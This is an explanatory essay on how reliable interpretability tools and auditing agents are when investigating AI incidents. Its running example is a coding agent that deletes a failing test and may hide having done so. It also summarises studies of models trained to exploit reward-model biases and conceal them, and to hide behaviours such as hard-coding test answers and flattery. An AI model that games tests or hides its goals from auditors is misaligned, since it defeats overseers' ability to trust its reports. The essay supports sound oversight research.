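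Other comparisons do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained versions. Experiments on specific behaviour can also provide evidence that an average score can't. The Dallas experiment is one example, because a random network contains no information about state capitals for researchers to change.

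### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation like a figure estimated from a sample, such as a poll result, which needs a margin of error and a comparison with chance. They would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then:

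L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures how far apart two answers are. For a circuit, one question might be what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Researchers would report the lowest error they could achieve, because even the best explanation on their list may be poor. They would also report how much the result varies between datasets and training runs, and any other explanations that do equally well.

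In the paper's example of a tie, either of two components is enough to produce the output. Suppose that either the note or the demand for a passing test is enough to make the coding agent delete the test, and that every observed run has both or neither. An explanation that mentions only the note predicts every run correctly, and so does an equally simple one that mentions only the demand. Suppressing one component at a time rules out both explanations, because the agent still deletes the test.

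To compare a finding with chance, researchers repeat the whole analysis on B null versions, in which they have deliberately destroyed the mechanism in question. They then calculate:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 null versions, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to linear probes, using 100 randomised networks as null versions. Probes on every layer of BERT detected whether a film review was positive better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and remains after a pass through random layers.

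In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers explained significantly more than those on the random layers. Across the three experiments, the null comparison removed one finding, narrowed another and confirmed the third.

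The paper argues that many of the proposed improvements to interpretability methods, including random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its answer to researchers who would say that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. It also argues that anyone who believes a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. It exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses, so an investigator could browse features freely and apply the tests only to the explanation that goes into the report.

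A network with random weights is a poor null version for most incidents, because it can't run commands and so would never delete a test. Investigators need to keep the model and break only the link they are testing. In the example with ten transcripts, they could shuffle which five runs count as deletions and repeat the entire search for a matching feature, 99 times over. Each search would find about 64 perfect features by chance, so every shuffle would do as well as the real data, and p would be (1 + 99)/100 = 1. With thirty transcripts, half of them deletions, chance would produce a perfect feature in only about one search in 16,000. If investigators found one in the real data, they could be fairly sure it was linked to deletion, but they would still have to find out whether it was a cause.

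## What does it mean when the tools find nothing?

Suppose the investigators search the coding agent's activations for concealment and find no active feature with a relevant label when the agent deletes the test. The tools may have missed the mechanism, which seems to happen often with current tools, so the investigators can't conclude from this result that the agent wasn't hiding anything.

### Why a search can come back empty

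The agent may have no mechanism for concealment and have deleted the test by mistake. The SAE's dictionary may lack a feature for concealment, so that the signal is part of the dark matter. The concept may be spread over many features, none of which stands out. The investigators may have looked at the wrong layer or token, for instance if the agent settled on its plan two hundred steps earlier. Or the transcript may be so unlike the SAE's training data that the features don't respond as usual.

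Even a well-labelled feature can be inactive on text that fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. They tested features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, so poorly written passages don't explain most of the failures. They also excluded 79% of the features they sampled, partly because many were too rare to test, and a concealment feature could easily be that rare.

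If the investigators have other transcripts in which they know whether the agent concealed something, they can test most of these possibilities:

| Possible reason | Test |
|---|---|
| The dictionary has no such feature | Train a linear probe on the full activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions, and see whether the first does better |
| The concept is spread over many features | Train classifiers on 1, 5 and 20 features, and see whether accuracy rises |
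| Wrong layer or token | Repeat the search at other layers and at earlier tokens |
| Unfamiliar input | Compare the SAE's error on the transcript with its error on ordinary text, then fine-tune the SAE on similar transcripts and search again |

No test shows directly that the mechanism is absent. Investigators can only become more confident of its absence by ruling out other reasons the tools might find nothing and by measuring how often the tools detect a mechanism that is present.

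### How much a null result is worth

Suppose the investigators think it equally likely that the agent has a concealment mechanism and that it doesn't. Their tools find such a mechanism in 40% of the cases where it exists, and wrongly report one in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. If they find nothing:

P(mechanism | nothing found) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%

So the null result lowers the probability only from 50% to 40%. A positive result from the same tools would have raised it to 80%. With a detection rate of 90%, a null result would have lowered it to 10%.

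Searching again may not help much, because a feature that was missing from the dictionary the first time will still be missing the second time. Another null result would lower the probability from 40% to about 31% only if the second search were independent of the first.

Investigators could measure the tools' detection and false-alarm rates by training twenty copies of the model to delete failing tests and hide it, and another twenty to delete them openly. A second team would then search all forty with the same tools, without knowing which copies are which, using transcripts as long as the one from the incident. Suppose this team finds concealment in 8 of the first twenty copies and reports it in 2 of the others. These results match the 40% and 10% rates used above, but twenty copies give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 19% to 64%,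 so the probability of concealment after a null result could be from 29% to 47%, even if the false-alarm rate is exactly 10%.

A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a natural one, because training for a single purpose could leave an unusually strong signal. The measured detection rate would then be too high for natural behaviours, and a null result in a real incident would be even weaker evidence that the behaviour is absent.

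### Inputs the dictionary wasn't trained on

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that the concepts an SAE finds depend on its training data. Incident transcripts can differ from that data.

For one thing, they are much longer. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) trained its SAEs on sequences of only 128 tokens. Features learned from short passages may not capture something that develops slowly, such as an agent losing track of its goal.

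Tool output, with its error messages and file listings, also looks unlike ordinary prose. A high number of active features might be a warning sign. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with a small model trained on simple stories without typos. As the researchers added typos to the model's input, the number of different SAE features that activated rose almost linearly. Investigators could compare this number for the incident transcript and for ordinary text of the same length, although the experiment doesn't show that this warning sign works for tool output.

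A feature can also miss its concept in another language. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't activate at all on the French for "living room". A concealment feature might similarly miss a plan that the agent wrote in another language.

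Finally, the model may have changed since the SAE was trained. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) applied SAEs from the start of a training run to the same model 200 steps later. The cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions fell from 0.987 to 0.971 on one dataset. The share of an activation that a reconstruction misses is roughly 1 − cos², so it more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.7%.

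*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) tests whether a dictionary is merely out of date by fine-tuning the old SAE on the new model's activations. If this removes the extra error, the dictionary was the problem. If the error persists, the model's representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary can't fix.

### Searching for harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, tested how well SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other sources and used other jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

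A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. A classifier that combined about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The original SAEs had been trained without the chat model's own replies, but fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

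The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On familiar test prompts, their AUC was only 0.0018 lower than that of probes trained on the full activations. On unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower, a gap about 27 times as large. Someone who checked the SAE only on familiar prompts would have had almost no warning that it was discarding relevant information.

Several of the reasons in the table seem to apply here. The reconstructions had lost some of the signal, the classifiers needed many features, and the SAEs had been trained on the wrong kind of text. Smith and colleagues add that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. In that case, an SAE without a harmful-intent feature would describe the model correctly, but an investigator who searched the feature list for one would still miss information that a simple probe could extract almost perfectly.

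Marks, whose team repaired the profession classifier described earlier, objected that this experiment doesn't show whether SAEs are complete. Even with a perfect dictionary, he argued, a classifier restricted to a few features might not work better on unfamiliar data than one that uses the whole activation. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that such a large gap still suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Marks is right that the comparison between classifiers is weak evidence about completeness, but his objection doesn't apply to the probes on the reconstructions, which weren't restricted to a few features.

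Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had been on the front page. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE classifiers included. When training data were plentiful, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 tasks, but including the SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. SAEs also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than simple probes on eight sets of unfamiliar data. The researchers acknowledge that even a model's true concepts might give a classifier only a small advantage, so the results don't settle whether SAEs are useful in general.

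In both studies, SAEs were better at revealing things the researchers weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark feature separated their harmless requests from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They could then correct the data. This is a good reason to browse features for ideas, but it doesn't make an empty search more reliable.

### What newer dictionaries can do

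Some SAEs from 2026 are better, though it's hard to say by how much. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues trained SAEs that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but only marginally on Kantamneni's 113 tasks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of SAEBench's measures shouldn't be used. The most reliable measure he tested was based on Kantamneni's tasks, where the gains were marginal, and even this measure distinguished variants of the same type of SAE poorly.

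Progress on unfamiliar inputs is clearer. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one dictionary on several language models and then adapted it to others, including a model released after the dictionary's training. The adapted dictionary reconstructed the new models' activations about as well as SAEs trained specifically for them, so investigators may not need to train one from scratch for each new checkpoint. However, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the feature they need.

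To analyze long transcripts, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation (*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*). In one turn, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary SAE's features reflected only digits and numerical reasoning. The researchers chose their examples by hand to show this contrast. Averaging also shrinks a signal on one token of a 500-token turn to 1/500 of its strength, so a brief thought of concealment could disappear.

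Training an SAE on the right data may help more than changing its design. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained an SAE on the activations of the robot-control model under study, and many of its features kept the same meaning in new episodes. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also applied SAEs to robot-control models and found features associated with failures caused by hallucination.

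### An agent that invented buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied the usual interpretability tools to an agent's mistakes on live websites. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. It invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions instead of choosing from the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list.

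The tools explained part of this behaviour. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted invented actions with an AUC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything. Steering along a probe direction corrected 85% of invented actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones. The percentages imply that the test had only about 40 invented actions. A method for reading likely words from intermediate layers showed the model settling on general terms like "Search" and "Find", which reflected the intended action rather than the options on the page.

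Aghzal and colleagues couldn't identify which components or which part of the input caused the mistakes. Their best combination of changes to attention heads and MLP blocks corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes. Activation patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not which property of the list. Steering became less effective when they replaced the list's JSON code with a numbered list, correcting 58% of mistakes instead of 85%.

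The 131,072-feature SAE was even less helpful. The ten features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues think this is because the SAE was trained on ordinary text rather than agent transcripts. The robot studies make that plausible, but Aghzal's team didn't train an SAE on agent data to check. They also applied the SAE only at layer 27, although steering had worked best at layer 17, so they may have searched the wrong layer.

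Long trajectories cause a further problem because activation patching needs two comparable runs. The team tried to make such pairs by removing a valid action that the agent had chosen and rerunning the agent. It invented an action in only 38% of these cases. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages, so there was little point in copying activations between them.

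The agent could also get the same information from more than one place. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element before. When the researchers corrupted the list of actions in these steps, the agent could recover its choice from its history. Someone who saw only these cases might conclude that the agent didn't use the list.

### What simpler probes add

A null result from a linear probe can be more informative because the probe's detection rate is easier to measure. If a probe finds 90% of known cases of concealment in similar transcripts and rarely gives false alarms, a negative result is good evidence against concealment. Investigators can also use probes as a baseline for SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared the two on artificial activations whose true features were known. Linear probes detected the most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while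 the best SAE reached about 0.88.

But a probe needs labelled examples, so investigators have to guess the mechanism first. A probe for concealment would not test for a habit of getting clean test results by any means. It could also detect information that the model stores but doesn't use, or learn the format of the examples along with the concept, as the web agent's probe did.

Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they struggle with long contexts and many-turn conversations, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A probe trained on short conversations could therefore miss concealment in the coding agent's transcript for the same reason as the SAE, unless the investigators have tested it on planted cases of similar length and format.

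## Do people trust interpretability results too readily?

Investigators can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. They might believe that the coding agent was hiding its failure because the attribution graph looks rigorous, because they suspected concealment from the start and looked mainly for signs of it, or because the explanation resembles familiar stories about people covering up mistakes. Researchers have found evidence of all three tendencies, though mostly in people who were using older tools or reading about other sciences.

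### Trusting a tool because it looks technical

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six of them worked with a type of model simple enough to plot one input at a time. The other five used SHAP, a popular tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The researchers built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each:

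| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| 10% of high earners had their age replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One employer appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| The model was decades out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty mistakes were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

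Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Participants did well on the last two problems, which depend more on general judgement than on reading a plot. They noticed the four flaws in the data in only 11 of 44 cases, but still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the plots. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", then decided it made sense. Others trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. Two participants, however, made little use of a tool they found unclear.

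Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw explanations with scrambled input names, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, as they should have been, but no less confident in the explanations. They were also about as willing to deploy the model. About two thirds of all participants considered it ready to deploy, although fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores in any of the plots measured.

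Psychologists have studied a similar effect with neuroscience. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad explanations just restated the finding. Adding an irrelevant remark about brain scans raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts.

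Later results are weaker and less consistent. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect in laypeople. Pictures of brains seem to add little. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook (2013) found little evidence that such images are unusually persuasive. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) describe an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience text improved ratings but adding an image had no further effect.

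Väth and colleagues also ran two studies. In the first, 887 students each rated one explanation of the same finding on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's. In the second, which used 18 findings and 430 people online, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But the experts weren't significantly better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones. If this carries over to AI, interpretability researchers may be hard to impress with jargon but still accept an explanation that explains nothing. For example, "The agent hid the deletion because its concealment feature was active" could easily explain nothing, unless somebody has tested what the feature does.

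### When seeing inside a model hides its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a clearer view of a model helps people notice when it goes wrong, as investigators might hope. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its estimates. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

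People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. They didn't follow its estimates more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The more worrying result involved an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who were shown the formula could see the reason for this mistake, yet they corrected the price less than people who weren't shown the formula. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

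Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved their estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake.

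An attribution graph contains far more detail than a formula with two terms, so distraction could be a bigger problem for incident investigators. They might study the graph closely and overlook something odd in the transcript, such as the note about the unreliable test. But these participants were laypeople doing a short online task, and investigators have more training and more time.

### Finding what one is looking for

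An investigator who suspects a particular mechanism may have an advantage over one who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a model before. Some of the models relied on a misleading cue that the researchers had added to the training images, such as a text tag. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible cues.

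Participants saw one of three types of explanation or none. SmoothGrad produces saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image. TCAV measures how much the prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance. The third method ranks the training images by their influence. The median recommendations for the flawed models, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
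|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the flawed models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked when people didn't know about the cue. The explanations did make people more hesitant, with a median rating of 3 (neutral) instead of 4, but that wouldn't keep a faulty model out of use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view of whether some types of explanation can reveal unknown cues.

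In separate tests without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't rely on it. Someone who suspected the tag would therefore see apparent support for the suspicion whether or not the model relied on it. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms.

This makes confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, hard to notice. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. People judged the study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs, but criticised the same study when it didn't.

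Unequal scrutiny of this kind can produce support from a worthless test. Imagine a check that points to concealment half the time, whatever the agent was doing. An investigator who suspects concealment accepts a result that supports it, but assumes that something went wrong after any other result and repeats the check once. If the two runs are independent, the chance of ending up with support for concealment is:

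0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

A colleague who suspected an honest mistake and did the same would find support for that suspicion 75% of the time. Rerunning a check after a surprising result looks like good practice, unlike choosing the most convincing prompt, so both could do it without feeling biased. They could avoid the problem by deciding in advance how many times to run the check and counting every result.

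### Accepting a familiar story

Some explanations convince people who had no prior hypothesis, because they resemble something those people already understand. One of Kaur's participants saw a scrambled explanation and still concluded that education, full-time work, marriage and race led to a high income, "which makes actual sense". This was a reasonable account of American incomes, but the tool hadn't shown that the model used those inputs in that way.

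*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes interviews with eight people who saw only the words that a classifier used to detect fake reviews. All eight were confused. Some ignored the words, while others made up explanations that had no basis in the model's behaviour. After they received descriptions of the language patterns behind the words, they reasoned more carefully and questioned the descriptions.

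*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews research in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label. Explanations built from attribution graphs and labelled features can easily have all three properties without being faithful to the model.

People may need less evidence to believe that the coding agent lied to hide its failure than to believe that training had rewarded clean test results. The first explanation has a motive and a familiar sequence of events, while the second is less familiar and has no one to blame. Either could be true, so both should require the same amount of evidence.

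### How far this applies to newer tools

Researchers have published little direct evidence on how people read SAE features, attribution graphs or NLA text. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *PatchLens* that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability results comes from other methods. They built a tool that lets non-experts do activation patching and use the logit lens, which shows the words closest to an intermediate activation.

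An experiment with 61 non-experts compared a new tool with an interactive guide to how transformers work. It didn't establish whether either group learned more, but 21 of the 32 people using the new tool wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 using the guide. In an earlier workshop, nine of the ten philosophy students who finished the exercise found potentially interesting behaviour with the logit lens. One of them remained unsure how to draw general conclusions from it, and several asked for a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed. These are the right doubts to have, but neither study tested whether people would notice a false explanation.

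In an experiment with 80 participants, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025, *Neural Transparency*) showed people scores for traits such as empathy and sycophancy while they designed a chatbot. The scores were calculated from a small Llama model's activations. Seeing the scores increased people's trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. People's own estimates differed from the scores for 11 of 15 traits. Karny and colleagues treat these differences as errors by the participants, which assumes that the scores are right.

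The older studies are a better guide to habits than to error rates, because SHAP plots and house-price formulas have little in common with a graph of features. An investigator at an AI company may also have helped to build the tools, and that expertise should help. In Kaur's survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, although some experienced participants still trusted their intuition and saw no problem. NLA text may be harder to read critically because it is in plain English. A reader who would ask what an axis on an unfamiliar plot means may not question a fluent sentence about what the model was thinking.

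### What helps people find faults

Some people in these studies used explanations well. In Kaur's survey, one participant asked about the spike at ages 37 and 38, and another, with only two months of machine learning experience, was also worried by it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from their own model's formula that it gave too much weight to bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. They were looking for a way to make the model fail, while their participants were trying to estimate a price. Incident investigators could do something similar, for example by looking for a transcript in which their explanation makes a wrong prediction.

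Making a judgement before seeing the model may also help. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment, people priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and those who later saw its formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the warning, because the researchers didn't randomly assign whether people guessed first. Investigators could still write down what they expect, and what would change their minds, before opening a feature list.

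Showing people the case against an explanation seems promising too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people were wrong when they accepted an answer from a language model:

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against an answer, and very high when they saw only arguments for it. Each condition had only 25 people, and the explanations were about answers rather than activations. It is also easier to object to an answer than to give a complete rival explanation, which for the coding agent would have to explain the deletion without assuming concealment.

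Hiding the team's preferred hypothesis from the analyst would address confirmation bias more directly. The Anthropic researchers took a related precaution when they labelled and grouped features before measuring their effects. But an analyst who knows nothing about the possible causes may miss them, as happened to the participants who didn't know about the misleading cues. The team could give the analyst a list of possible mechanisms, including concealment and a habit of getting clean test results, without revealing which one it favours. None of these researchers tested that arrangement.

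Investigators could also test their own report with scrambled explanations like Kaur's. They would give some colleagues the real explanation of the deletion and others a version with the feature labels shuffled, then ask each group how convincing its version is. If the ratings are similar, the real explanation's plausibility isn't evidence that it is correct.

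## How often do AI agents running these tools name the wrong cause?

Investigators can have an interpretability agent, which is a language model, run these tools on another model and write a diagnosis. Researchers test how often these agents are wrong by giving them models with a problem they planted. In the main tests, agents missed the planted problem in 42% to more than 97% of runs, depending on the task and the tools. In some of these runs the agent gave a false diagnosis, and in others it found only symptoms, but researchers rarely report the two outcomes separately.

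### How an interpretability agent works

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works out what each component of a known circuit does. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and starts with results from ten example prompts. In each round, it interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and requests more experiments, giving its reasons. It can check where an attention head attends, use the logit lens, or do activation patching on prompts it has written. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

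An agent investigating the deleted test could work in much the same way:

```
read the transcript and the list of active features
repeat:
    write down possible causes
    choose an experiment, run it and read the result
    revise the list of causes
until no further experiment seems worthwhile
write the diagnosis
```

The agent chooses which experiments to run and when to stop, so nothing in this loop forces it to look for evidence against the explanation it favours.

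### A test with a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues created a well-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 features that supposedly raise or lower the scores all reward models give. For example, recipes supposedly score higher if they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these supposed biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover why the model behaves oddly, not just notice that it puts chocolate in recipes.

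*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. This is a very rough baseline because, with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single run of its investigator agent failed 87% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings lowered the failure rate to 58%. Anthropic had used the same test model while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

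Training data seems to have been important to these successes. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the earlier agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the synthetic documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the training data, which would help little with an incident that no particular document caused.

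For their own benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the SAE and the NLA on generic data and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time and agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time. Even with NLAs, agents failed in at least 85% of runs. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found text that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it revealed only the symptom.

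The NLA result also depended on choices that an investigator might not think to question. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the odd preferences but not reward models. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules undervalued it. The change was reasonable, but it probably favoured the agents with NLAs.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

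AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of its ten guesses to be right. This task is easier than naming a cause, because the agent only has to identify the behaviour.

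| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | At least one guess right | All ten guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Text completion, with help | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with help | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with help | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

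"With help" means that another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. Agents that had to write their own prompts for these three tools did no better than agents that had only chat, partly because they underused the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues note that agents often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to chatting.

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. On the easiest group of models, tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The SAE helped little overall, although on one model that criticised AI regulation it raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16.

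Even a correct clue might not lead to the right answer. In one hidden behaviour, the model hard-codes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible and presents this as a complete solution, which is close to something the coding agent might do. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for hard-coded answers.

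### How a guess becomes a confident diagnosis

Anthropic found that its investigator tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with more data seemed to assume early on that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there.

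A tool can also supply the early hypothesis. In AuditBench, agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agents then followed up.

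An agent can then collect a lot of supporting evidence that means very little. Suppose it sees the label "concealment" and runs five independent tests of the coding agent. Each test comes out positive 80% of the time if the agent was concealing its failure, and 70% of the time if it made an honest mistake. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the odds of concealment after five positive results are:

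(0.80 / 0.70)⁵ ≈ 1.95 to 1

That is a probability of about 66%, but a report listing five confirmations would sound much more certain. A single test that was positive in 80% of concealment cases and 10% of honest mistakes would have given odds of 8 to 1.

Some agents don't have the tools to test whether a feature affects the model's output. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the SAE feature that best represents a given concept, choosing from about 131,000. The best agent's features were almost as good as the experts' at separating texts about the concept from other texts (92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9). For steering the model's output towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their measurements. However, the agents could only measure activations while they searched,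 so they couldn't test steering before choosing a feature. The experts also had an advantage because some of their features came from public collections of steering examples.

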